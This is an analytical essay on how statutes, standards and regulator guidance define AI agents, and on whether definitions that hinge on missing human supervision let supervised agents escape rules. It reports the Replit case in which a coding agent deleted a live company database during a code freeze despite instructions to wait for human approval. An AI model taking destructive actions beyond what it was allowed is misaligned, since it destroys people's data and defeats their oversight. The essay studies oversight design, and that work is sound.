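# Definitions of AI Agents That Depend on Missing Human Oversight, and Their Effect on Oversight Design

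## Agency, autonomy and human oversight

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as code, web browsers or payment accounts. Many of the rules that governments, standards bodies and employers now write for agents describe them partly by how little human supervision they have. If low supervision is a condition for a rule to apply, an agent that waits for a person's consent may fall outside the rule, however much it can do. Whether it does depends on the rule's other conditions, and other law may still cover the same system.

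A company might give a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, credentials for its production systems (the live servers and databases that customers use). An engineer first runs the agent with an approval prompt, which displays each command and waits for a person to approve it. The engineer then turns the prompt off and runs the agent again with the same model, tools and credentials. The agent can issue a command that would wipe the customer database in both runs, but a person has the chance to refuse it only when the prompt is on.

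Ordinary products have separate settings for what an agent can do and when it needs human approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes both. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must get the user's approval before acting, and users can turn the prompts off in any sandbox mode. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar division. Its permission modes determine whether it prompts the user before an action, and isolation determines what the action can reach once it runs.

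By default, Codex can write only to the current workspace and has no network access, and it asks for approval when a task needs more than that. An agent with a person available to approve requests may therefore do more than the same agent running alone inside its sandbox.

### Agency, autonomy and capability

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that people use the word for systems that call tools, systems that independently pursue a multi-step objective and systems that adapt over time. The survey treats goal-directed behavior, autonomy and interaction with an environment as separate dimensions. It also quotes two company definitions that differ on supervision. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own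 process and use of tools. An agent that stops for consent at every step arguably fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's.

Goal pursuit here means that the system chooses its own steps towards a result that someone has set. Its action scope is the range of actions open to it, including how far they reach and whether anyone can undo them. Agency is what the system can perceive and change, given its tools, data and permissions. Autonomy is how far people have set it up to act without human involvement. Capability, meaning how well the underlying model performs tasks, is separate from these. For example, a mediocre model connected to a payment system has more agency than a brilliant one connected only to a calculator.

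The distinction between agency and autonomy comes largely from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They imagine an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. This agent has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

The distinction between agency and autonomy was central to a dispute over an outage in December 2025. The outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed it to AI, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, requests authorization by default. The spokesperson called it "a user access control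 issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That diagnosis places the fault in agency, and Amazon has an interest in it. Yet one of the company's remedies, mandatory peer review for production access, adds a human check. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the requirement covers access by an agent.

### Before, during and after an action

Human oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement by which people limit, approve, monitor, stop or correct what a system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, offers a narrower working definition in which people deliberately monitor a system and intervene when risks call for it. Such oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and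 enough control to change it. An engineer who clicks yes without reading meets neither condition, although a rule that requires only human involvement might count that click as oversight.

The timing of oversight determines what it can achieve. Approval before an action can prevent it. Monitoring during an action lets a person interrupt it, but does not undo what has already happened. Review afterwards can only correct damage that is still repairable. For example, an engineer who learns from the next morning's logs that a database has been deleted cannot recover it without a backup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent's asking only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions when an agent can act irreversibly.

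*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action once the chains of actions grow long. It recommends a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that constantly intervening in single actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while intervening on aggregate patterns comes too late for some harms. It points to guardrails that people set before deployment.

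*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the finished code, and they discussed reviewing the most. They rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this was because developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. One participant read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews show what heavy users in well-resourced firms do, but not how common each habit is.

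"Without human oversight" can therefore mean several things. When the coding agent's approval prompt is off, its actions need no approval, but the engineer may still be watching the screen, may have restricted the agent's credentials and may read the changes afterwards. Whether a drafter calls the agent unsupervised depends on whether they count only approval as oversight or also count later review.

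### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate the scale with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and one request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How user and agent divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request and executes nothing without the user's say. |
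| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the plan and take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks the user for preferences and direction. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all decisions. The user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

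Since the same agent can occupy every row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

Their case rests on constructed examples, but at least one large company runs agents this way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework at ExxonMobil that grades what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do on separate five-level scales. One deployed system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The company rates its capability at level 4, enough to pursue a goal through an open-ended workflow, but permits it to operate only at level 3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. The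 company could restrict the system further, to giving advice, without reassessing its capability.

Autonomy is not completely independent of capability. In the ExxonMobil framework, capability limits how much autonomy an agent may have. Developers can restrict a strong agent as much as they like, but removing people from a weak agent's work makes sense only for simple, well-defined tasks. Feng and colleagues sketch a test of autonomy whose results also depend on capability. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until it succeeds often enough, and assign an autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A better model would therefore score higher even if nobody had changed the agent's design.

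The labels need care when used alongside legal wording. "Approver" does not describe an engineer who consents to every command, because a level 4 user signs off only on blockers. A coding agent that asks for consent before each command plans for itself, as at levels 3 and 4, but executes nothing without approval, as at level 1. The "user" also does not have to be human. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so an agent that consults another agent at every turn has low autonomy on their scale even if no person is involved. Machine review has become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a classifier, a second AI model, reviews actions in place of the person. This arrangement will fare differently under a supervision test that requires "review" than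 under one that requires "human review".

Feng and colleagues also concede that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses risks similar to those of a level 4 agent that can do so once a user gives a simple approval. This matters for every rule that relies on human supervision.

### Five levels of agency

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines the matching scale for agency. At level 1 the system reasons over text it is given and has no tools. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as a sandboxed program that checks a form for missing fields. Level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At level 4 the system can write to outside systems in ways that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record. Level 5 covers writes that are hard to undo, such as payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records.

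The same model can be at level 3 in one deployment and level 5 in another because its tools and permissions differ. On this account, reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorized it. A person's approval determines whether a payment goes out but doesn't make it easier to recover. The coding agent with production credentials is at level 5 whether its approval prompt is on or off.

Safin and Balta then place four example configurations on the two axes.

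| Configuration | Agency | Autonomy | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a document and copies out the summary. |
| B. Supertool | High | Low | A person triggers each step, and the agent updates the database or sends the formal notice. |
| C. Autonomous monitor | Read-only | High | An agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. |
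| D. Transformative agent | High | High | An agent carries out a whole procurement filing and writes to official records at every step. |

The coding agent is close to B when its approval prompt is on, and moves towards D when the prompt is off. Codex can also run in read-only mode with no approval prompts, which is roughly C. A rule based only on supervision would cover C, which cannot alter any record, and could miss B, which can make changes that are very hard to reverse. The defence of such a rule is that in B somebody decides on each step and can answer for it.

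Safin and Balta call the axes orthogonal but also coupled. Both can be true because every combination of agency and autonomy can be described and built, but some are more workable than others. When people are less involved, they have fewer chances to catch an error before it takes effect, so the agent has to be reliable by itself, and a careful designer will limit what it can affect. Closer supervision allows for more powerful tools. Legal requirements for human involvement reinforce this trade-off. Safin and Balta draw it as a set of curves, which they state are qualitative. The design argument is sensible but still lacks measurements, and a better model would shift the curves.

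Safin and Balta give six design tactics for changing a system's agency or autonomy. They also describe a public-sector system that classifies incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but left that checkpoint out of the production version as the classifier became more accurate. Now only low-confidence items go to a person. The system's agency stays at level 4, but its autonomy is level 5 for most documents and level 4 for the doubtful ones, so any statement of how much supervision it has must specify which documents are meant.

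The top of the autonomy scale also differs between the two papers. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user's only control at level 5 is an off-switch. In Safin and Balta's, the person monitors the system and can intervene. If a definition describes a system as operating "without human intervention", it could mean that nobody is able to intervene or that nobody has to.

### Scope clauses and duties

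A legal rule normally has a scope clause that determines which systems it covers, and duties that set out what the people responsible for those systems must do. To keep the two separate, EU drafters conventionally leave free-standing obligations out of definitions. Human oversight can appear in either place, with very different effects.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Oversight is a duty that follows once a system qualifies as high-risk on other grounds. Under a supervision test, the level of oversight instead determines the rule's scope, and the rule applies to a system because human review is missing or slight.

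Two hypothetical rules show the difference. The first covers any agent that can change production data, and requires the company to keep logs, report serious incidents and make sure a person can stop the agent. The second requires the same logging and reporting, but only for agents that change production data without human review. When the prompt asking an engineer to approve the coding agent's changes is off, both rules apply. When it is on, the first rule still applies, and the prompt helps the company comply. The second rule no longer applies, so the company no longer has to keep logs or report incidents under it.

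The drafter may have intended that result. If the danger is that no responsible person is involved, logs and reports can substitute for that person's oversight, and they are less necessary when someone is deciding each step. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep people involved, since those that do avoid the extra paperwork. It works less well when the duties serve another purpose, such as telling a regulator about a data breach caused by an action the engineer approved by mistake.

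The placement also affects what a regulator can do when human review exists on paper but rarely alters an outcome. If oversight is a duty, such review is a breach, and the regulator can demand improvement. If the rule covers only agents that lack oversight, the company can argue that the rule never applied, and the regulator has to win that argument before it can enforce anything else. If a drafter covers only unsupervised agents and then requires supervision, an agent leaves the rule's scope once the company assigns it a reviewer, and the rule can no longer require that the reviewer have the time, training or authority to say no.

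## How statutes, standards and official guidance define AI agents

Turning on an approval prompt takes a coding agent outside a rule only if the rule is limited to agents that lack supervision. Of twelve official texts that define AI systems, AI agents or "agentic AI", none clearly sets such a limit. Four mention low supervision in their definitions, alongside features such as goals, planning and tools, and one of those four has a passage that might amount to a limit.

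Of the five texts discussed here, only the EU AI Act is binding law. It does not define agents separately, so they fall under its definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Senator Mark Warner. The other three are voluntary standards or frameworks: ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies; the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA); and the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

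Data protection authorities wrote another three. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). Spain's authority, the AEPD, issued the guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published early-stage guidance, while acknowledging that agentic AI has no legal definition. The remaining texts are *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization; a 2025 European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape; and guidance from the governments of New South Wales and New Zealand. The quotations from the AI Act, NIST's framework, the ICO, the Commission, and the New South Wales and New Zealand governments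 are taken from the survey of definitions in Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026).

A definition makes limited supervision a condition if it excludes closely supervised systems. It treats supervision as a matter of degree if it covers systems with more or less supervision. Some texts only describe agents as independent or lightly supervised, without making clear whether a supervised system would still count. Others do not mention supervision.

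| Text and term | Operative words | Goal pursuit | Action scope | Number of agents | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | Explicit or implicit objectives | Outputs that influence an environment | Not specified | Degree |
| NIST framework, "AI system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | A given set of objectives | Outputs that influence an environment | Not specified | Degree |
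| OECD, "AI agents" | "a degree of autonomy" | Specific goals | Acts on its environment, with tools as needed | Not specified | Degree |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | "minimal human supervision" | Complex objectives over long periods | Acts in open-ended environments | Several | Description |
| IMDA, "agents" | "some degree of independent planning" | A goal the user defines | Actions over multiple steps | One or more | Degree |
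| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | "takes actions to achieve its goals" | Its goals | Any action | One | Absent, unless "automated" implies it |
| EDPS, "agentic AI" | "limited human interactions" | Goals, not isolated tasks | Tools, databases and other IT systems | Several | Description, possibly a condition |
| AEPD, "AI agent" | "uses language models to meet a goal" | A goal | Not specified | One | Absent |
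| UK ICO, "agentic AI" | "make decisions and take actions independently" | Implied | A language model combined with tools | Not specified | Description |
| European Commission, "agentic AI" | "minimal human intervention" | Sets goals | Plans and executes tasks | Several | Description |
| New South Wales, "AI agent" | "little or no human input" | A goal | Acts through models, tools and data | Not specified | Description |
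| New Zealand, "agentic AI" | "autonomously perform tasks" | Tasks on someone's behalf | Available tools | One is enough | Description |
| U.S. Senate draft, "custodial user agent" | "scope-limited, and revocable" | Implied | Dealings with large online platforms | Not specified | Absent, but the user must authorize the agent |

The four texts that mention low supervision are the OECD paper (for "agentic AI" only), the EDPS report, the Commission's report and the New South Wales guidance. If every phrase in a definition were read as a condition, all four would exclude closely supervised systems. They are only a third of the texts, however, and none of them is legislation. The count leaves out state bills such as California's SB 1106.

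No text treats low supervision as enough to make something an agent. A definition that did would cover many simple machines. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control.

It also matters whether a definition refers to what a system can do or to how someone is running it. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which bidt quotes, defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. An excavator with such a mode would still meet the definition while somebody is driving it. Osmond and Jego likewise present the Commission's and New South Wales's phrases as describing what the systems can do. If that is right, a coding agent that could run alone would satisfy this part of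 both definitions even when it is set to ask for approval.

### Definitions that allow for more or less autonomy

The AI Act's definition covers machine-based systems that are designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The autonomy wording may imply some minimum, but a coding agent that asks for approval before running commands would meet it, because the agent still works out which commands to propose. The definition also covers a chatbot that only drafts text, which is a drawback for anyone who wants rules specific to agents. But this breadth also means a company cannot take an agent out of the definition by adding a human reviewer.

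NIST's framework is more explicit about the range, covering arrangements between people and AI from fully autonomous to fully manual. In early 2026 NIST also began work specifically on agents, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agent systems, listening sessions on barriers to adoption and a concept paper on identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its subject as "agents capable of autonomous actions", and the coding agent has that capability whether or not anyone is approving its commands. The initiative's aims of security and interoperability also apply to supervised agents. For example, an attacker who steals the coding agent's credentials can use them even if the agent is set to ask for approval.

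Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework (May 2026) is the clearest on supervised agents. IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and instead lists common features, such as that agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. The framework treats an agent's "action-space", roughly its action scope, separately from its autonomy.

IMDA grades human involvement in four steps, adapted from the user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed. They range from a person reviewing and approving every action to a person only observing, who may audit the actions afterwards. A system at any of these steps is an agent, and IMDA lists human approvals, along with tools and memory, among the components that an agent usually has. Turning on the coding agent's approval prompt would therefore change its autonomy, but it would still be an agent.

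Human involvement and the agent's instructions together determine autonomy in this framework. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgment, even if a person approves the actions of both, so a regulator who measured only approvals would miss the difference.

### Agents and autonomy in the ISO/IEC vocabulary

ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals. This is one of the broadest of the twelve definitions, and a thermostat arguably meets it. ISO/IEC published the text in 2022 and a corrected version in December 2025. Their draft amendment on generative AI (2025) is due for publication in March 2027, and work on a second amendment began in October 2025.

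The clause does not itself mention supervision, but it uses the term "automated", which the same vocabulary defines separately. Standards writers commonly use that term for a process that runs without human intervention under specified conditions. Even in that sense, an agent that can run unattended under some conditions would still be automated when an engineer chooses to approve its commands.

The vocabulary does refer to oversight in its definition of autonomy. According to bidt, ISO/IEC call a system autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". The coding agent would not meet this definition in either run, because the engineer sets the goal each time. bidt objects that the definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal in advance and the system decides only how to reach it. ISO/IEC define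 the two terms independently, so a system can be an AI agent without being autonomous. A law that used the term "autonomous AI agent" and adopted both definitions would cover very few systems, perhaps without its drafters intending this.

### The OECD's two terms

The OECD paper, published on 13 February 2026, compares existing definitions and maps them to the OECD's established definition of an AI system. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, most mention autonomy, and only four mention data or input. These counts don't distinguish features that a source only mentions from those it treats as conditions.

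The paper then distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", terms that people often use interchangeably. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper, describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that sense and change their surroundings and use tools when a goal requires it. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods. These systems operate in less predictable environments and are designed to work "with minimal human supervision".

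PPC Land also reports four grades of autonomy over actions. In the first and lowest, the system only recommends, and a person decides whether to act. In the second, the system suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves. In the third, it acts unless a person stops it. In the fourth, it acts without any human involvement. The coding agent is in the second grade when its approval prompt is on, the third when the prompt is off but the engineer is watching, and the fourth when it runs overnight. It has a degree of autonomy in all three cases, so it remains an "AI agent".

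The coding agent alone is never "agentic AI", because it is a single agent, so the OECD's wording about supervision can matter only for systems of several agents. Suppose the coding agent hands testing and documentation to other agents, and an engineer approves every command that any of them issues. The agents coordinate, divide tasks and pursue a long-running objective, but they do not work with minimal supervision. The OECD writes only that the term "generally refers to" systems with all these features, so it is unclear whether this one qualifies. It would clearly qualify if the engineer turned off the approvals.

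This ambiguity has little practical effect while the paper remains a conceptual study. The OECD presents it as groundwork and suggests that later typologies could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. A legislator who copied its definition of agentic AI into a law's scope clause, however, would have to decide whether minimal supervision was a condition. The French research institute Inria (2026) reviewed several definitions of agentic AI and identified two common characteristics: a level of autonomy to achieve a goal, and coordinated multi-agent collaboration with a connection to the environment. Inria did not list missing oversight.

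The OECD's use of "agency" could also cause confusion. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper uses the word to mean a capacity to form goals independently, reason over long periods and adapt strategically. The coding agent with production credentials has a lot of agency in Safin and Balta's sense, but perhaps not much in the OECD's, because an engineer sets its goals.

The choice of definition also affects adoption statistics. The OECD paper draws its figures partly from a Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 developers, about half of whom used AI agents at work or planned to. PPC Land quotes the survey's definition, which describes agents as software that "can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer who approves each of an agent's commands might reasonably have answered that they did not use agents, even though they did under the OECD's definition. The survey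 may therefore undercount developers who use supervised agents, although the word "can" makes it hard to know how respondents understood the question.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The EDPS text comes closest to a supervision test. It describes agentic AI as systems that act autonomously "with limited human interactions", and in particular without step-by-step instructions. Like the OECD, it reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Its example is a diagnostic system with four agents. One analyses medical images, another retrieves patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and treatments, and the last coordinates the others and manages interactions with users.

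The EDPS says most practical applications on the market in late 2025 were individual agents for specific tasks, operating in controlled environments "with significant human oversight". It concludes that "for this reason" they cannot count as agentic AI. It is unclear whether the reason is the oversight, the fact that each agent works alone, or both.

If oversight is the reason, this is a true supervision test. The term would no longer cover the diagnostic system if the hospital had a doctor approve each step, even if none of the four agents changed. The EDPS lends this reading some support when it goes on to contrast existing products with "genuinely autonomous" systems that nobody had yet implemented successfully.

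The number of agents is the more likely explanation. The EDPS distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI on that basis earlier in the chapter. It also accepts that agentic systems can range from needing some user input to being fully autonomous, which would make little sense if significant oversight disqualified a system. According to the report's foreword, people will become "shepherds" who oversee AI agents as they act.

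The label has no legal effect in either case. TechSonar is a foresight project that describes emerging technologies and their possible effects on privacy. Its chapter on agentic AI also raises concerns about ordinary AI agents, such as their need for extensive access to data on a person's device. The distinction may matter less in practice as multi-agent systems spread. Six months after the EDPS report appeared, IMDA described it as common for several agents to work together.

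The other two data protection authorities are further from defining agents by a lack of supervision. The AEPD's basic definition mentions only a goal and the use of language models. The ICO refers to "increased levels of autonomy", but two of the risks it identifies, overly wide purposes and access to more personal data than the agent needs, can also arise when an agent is supervised. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* reports that experts dispute whether full autonomy is desirable, and that some argue nobody should build fully autonomous systems.

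### Senator Warner's summary and his bill

*AI AGENT Act*, a short summary from Senator Warner's office, describes an AI agent as a system that can perceive its environment and act autonomously or by preset rules, and that makes decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". Anyone who read only the summary might expect the bill to cover unsupervised agents.

The definitions in the U.S. Senate draft do not contain that phrase. The draft defines "custodial user agent" rather than "AI agent". A custodial user agent is a software agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

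The draft is meant to open platforms to competition. Users could appoint such an agent to manage their purchases, posts and account settings on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and the platforms would have to provide an interface for it. The agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission. The agent would have to keep records of its actions, avoid benefiting itself in ways that harm the user, and get specific permission before passing its authority to another agent. These provisions would apply whether or not the user approves each purchase.

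The draft comes close to reversing a supervision test. A limited scope and a right to revoke are forms of human oversight in the broad sense, and an agent without them would not meet the definition. Such an agent would escape the draft's duties but would also have no right of access to the platforms, so most providers would want their agents to be covered. Under a rule that only imposes duties, providers are more likely to try to keep their agents outside the definition.

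### Osmond and Jego's criticism

Osmond and Jego judge official definitions much more harshly. In a paper dated March 2026, they examine eleven texts and find that none defines agentic AI precisely enough. Seven of the texts are in the table above. The other four are the general AI principles of the OECD and the G7, Singapore's 2020 AI framework, an academic working paper on AI that follows treaties, and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The AI Act is the only legislation among the eleven, so the survey shows more about how institutions talk about agents than about how the law treats them.

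Osmond and Jego's choice of sources also weakens some of their findings. They report that Singapore does not define agentic AI, but they rely on the 2020 framework, which IMDA's framework for agents has since supplemented. They focus on the 2020 framework's "human-out-of-the-loop" category, in which nobody oversees the execution of decisions, but that category describes one way of running an AI system and does not define an agent. They also rely partly on a law firm's summary for the ICO's position.

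They use the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud, as their standard of comparison, and conclude from it that a loop makes a system agentic. The model generates text, and a surrounding program interprets the text as a tool call, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until some condition ends it. By this definition, a single model in such a loop with write access to a live database is highly agentic, while a much more advanced model that only answers questions is not.

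Osmond and Jego then identify four recurring failures. They also propose a definition of their own, which has traces of each failure:

| Failure | What Osmond and Jego object to | Similar wording in their own definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Describing statistical text generation as reasoning, judging or deciding | "autonomously perceiving context, planning" |
| Architectural conflation | Requiring several agents, as the EDPS and the Commission do | Access to tools, external systems "and other agents" |
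| Levels-of-autonomy fallacy | Treating autonomy as a scale, as the AI Act and NIST do | "minimal human intervention" |
| Learning-and-memory myth | Claiming that agents learn during use, when the model's parameters do not change | "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback" |

Their strongest objection is to architectural conflation. What the coding agent can do to a customer database depends on its credentials and tools, and it can do damage without a second agent. Their explanation for the error, that computer scientists were not involved in the drafting, is less convincing because the technical literature makes the same distinction between AI agents and agentic AI. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, a 2025 taxonomy by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, is in the EDPS's suggested reading. The OECD, which also separates the two terms, held a workshop with more than 190 experts, and PPC Land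 names the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the contributors to the OECD's paper.

The point about learning is technically correct for a standard deployment, in which the developer freezes the model and the agent's "memory" is stored text that the program adds to later prompts. Regulators may still have reason to care, because stored text can change how the agent behaves later even if the model stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

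On anthropomorphism, Osmond and Jego make the useful practical argument that regulators should examine permissions and access controls instead of a system's supposed judgment. However, they overstate how firmly developers can bound an agent. They list the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, among the strict limits on its behavior. But elsewhere they dismiss a proposal for agents to check their own legality as "merely advanced prompt engineering", because written instructions do not physically prevent an action.

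Their rejection of autonomy as a scale is the point most relevant to supervision, and it is flawed. Putting a model in a loop with tools is a structural change, as they say, but developers can still vary how often a person intervenes in that loop, as the levels proposed by Feng and colleagues illustrate.

Osmond and Jego give two accounts of autonomy: the loop, and the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the tool call. Under the first account, the coding agent is autonomous in both runs. Under the second, it is autonomous only when the prompt is off. Their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and "minimal" is a matter of degree. An engineer who approves every command intervenes more than minimally, so the definition would probably exclude the supervised coding agent, even though its loop, tools and credentials are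 the same.

They also claim that regulators create a "de facto safe harbour", a category that escapes regulation in practice, by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems. This would leave out Level 3 agents, in which a single model plans and carries out several steps without persistence. The paper does not trace this threshold to any of the eleven texts, and none of the definitions it quotes contains it. The levels also differ from those of Feng and colleagues, whose scale depends on the user's role and not on persistence or the number of models. The paper calls levels of autonomy a fallacy, so it is odd that its main warning relies on them.

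A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The EDPS and the Commission reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, so a rule that adopted their wording would miss a single powerful agent. It would do so whether or not anyone supervised the agent, because the wording depends on the number of agents. A safe harbour would exist now only if the same text both imposed duties and excluded simpler agents. The AI Act imposes duties but its definition includes single agents, while the EDPS and Commission reports use the narrower definition but impose no duties.

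## How one clause changes which systems are covered

In the summer of 2026, four definitions of agentic AI were under consideration for a single California bill, SB 1106. The bill's purpose stayed much the same throughout, so comparing the definitions shows how wording alone affects which systems are covered.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February as a measure on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026), a tracking page from a California news organization, shows that a text about agents replaced the original on June 11. The new text defined "agentic artificial intelligence" and required the state's Office of Emergency Services to include such systems in its recommendations on AI threats to critical infrastructure. A July amendment would also have required the Department of Technology to add state agencies' agentic AI to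 its existing inventory of their high-risk automated decision systems.

Neither version imposed new duties on companies that build or sell agents. The definition mattered mainly because later laws could borrow it. California's definition of "artificial intelligence", for example, appeared in 13 code sections within eighteen months of taking effect, according to *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing.

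### The logic of a supervision test

In its simplest form, a supervision test covers a system that pursues goals, can act and lacks human review. Let G stand for pursuing a goal over several steps, A for being able to act through tools, and R for having a person review the actions. Then:

covered = G and A and not R

For the coding agent with production credentials, the test gives these results. The last row shows a variant of the test that depends on what the agent can do:

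| | Approval prompt off | Approval prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| G: pursues a goal over several steps | Yes | Yes |
| A: can change production data | Yes | Yes |
| R: a person reviews each action | No | Yes |
| Covered if it acts without review | Yes | No |
| Covered if it can act without review | Yes | Yes |

Turning on the prompt changes only R, but under the simple test that exempts the agent from the rule. Without the third condition, the rule would cover every system that has G and A. A supervision test therefore excludes exactly the supervised agents, from a calendar assistant to an agent that can delete a customer database.

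Drafters often write "minimal" or "limited" review instead of none. That makes R a matter of degree, so people argue about where the threshold lies. If an engineer approves only the riskiest 5% of commands, a company could reasonably call this serious review, and a regulator could reasonably call it minimal.

Adding a lack of human review as a condition with "and" can only reduce the number of systems a definition covers, while adding it with "or" can only increase the number, because a system that qualifies on other grounds stays covered however closely people watch it.

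### Acting without review and being able to

The main reply to the claim that supervised agents escape coverage, given in the last row of the table, is that many definitions cover a system that *can* act without review. The coding agent still can when its approval prompt is on, because the engineer can simply turn the prompt off. The condition describes the product on this capability reading, but on a configuration reading it describes how someone is running the product at the time, so the approval prompt removes coverage.

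If courts and regulators adopted the capability reading, a supervision test would rarely exempt a powerful agent from a rule. This reading is also easier to enforce. A regulator could often determine whether an agent is covered from the product's documentation, such as OpenAI's statement that users can turn off Codex's prompts in any sandbox mode. A configuration reading would require records of how each customer had set up the agent, and whether the agent was covered could change several times a day.

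But the reply depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a vendor builds the approval prompt into its product so that customers cannot remove it. The product cannot act without review, although the vendor could change that with an update. If possible updates counted, a plain chatbot would also qualify, because its developer could connect it to tools. A workable rule would count only what the system can do as supplied, including under any settings the customer can change. None of the four California wordings states such a rule.

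An approval requirement may also exist only as an instruction to the agent. The committee's staff recount a 2025 Fortune report about a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The deletion wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A court applying a configuration reading would have to choose between the instruction and what the software allowed. Under the capability reading, the agent clearly qualifies.

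The configuration reading is still defensible, because how dangerous an agent is depends partly on how people run it. A company that never runs its coding agent unattended could fairly object to duties designed for companies that do. Some wordings also leave little room for interpretation. "Operates without human review" most naturally describes how an agent is being run, while "capable of operating without human review" describes how it could be run.

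### Four wordings for one bill

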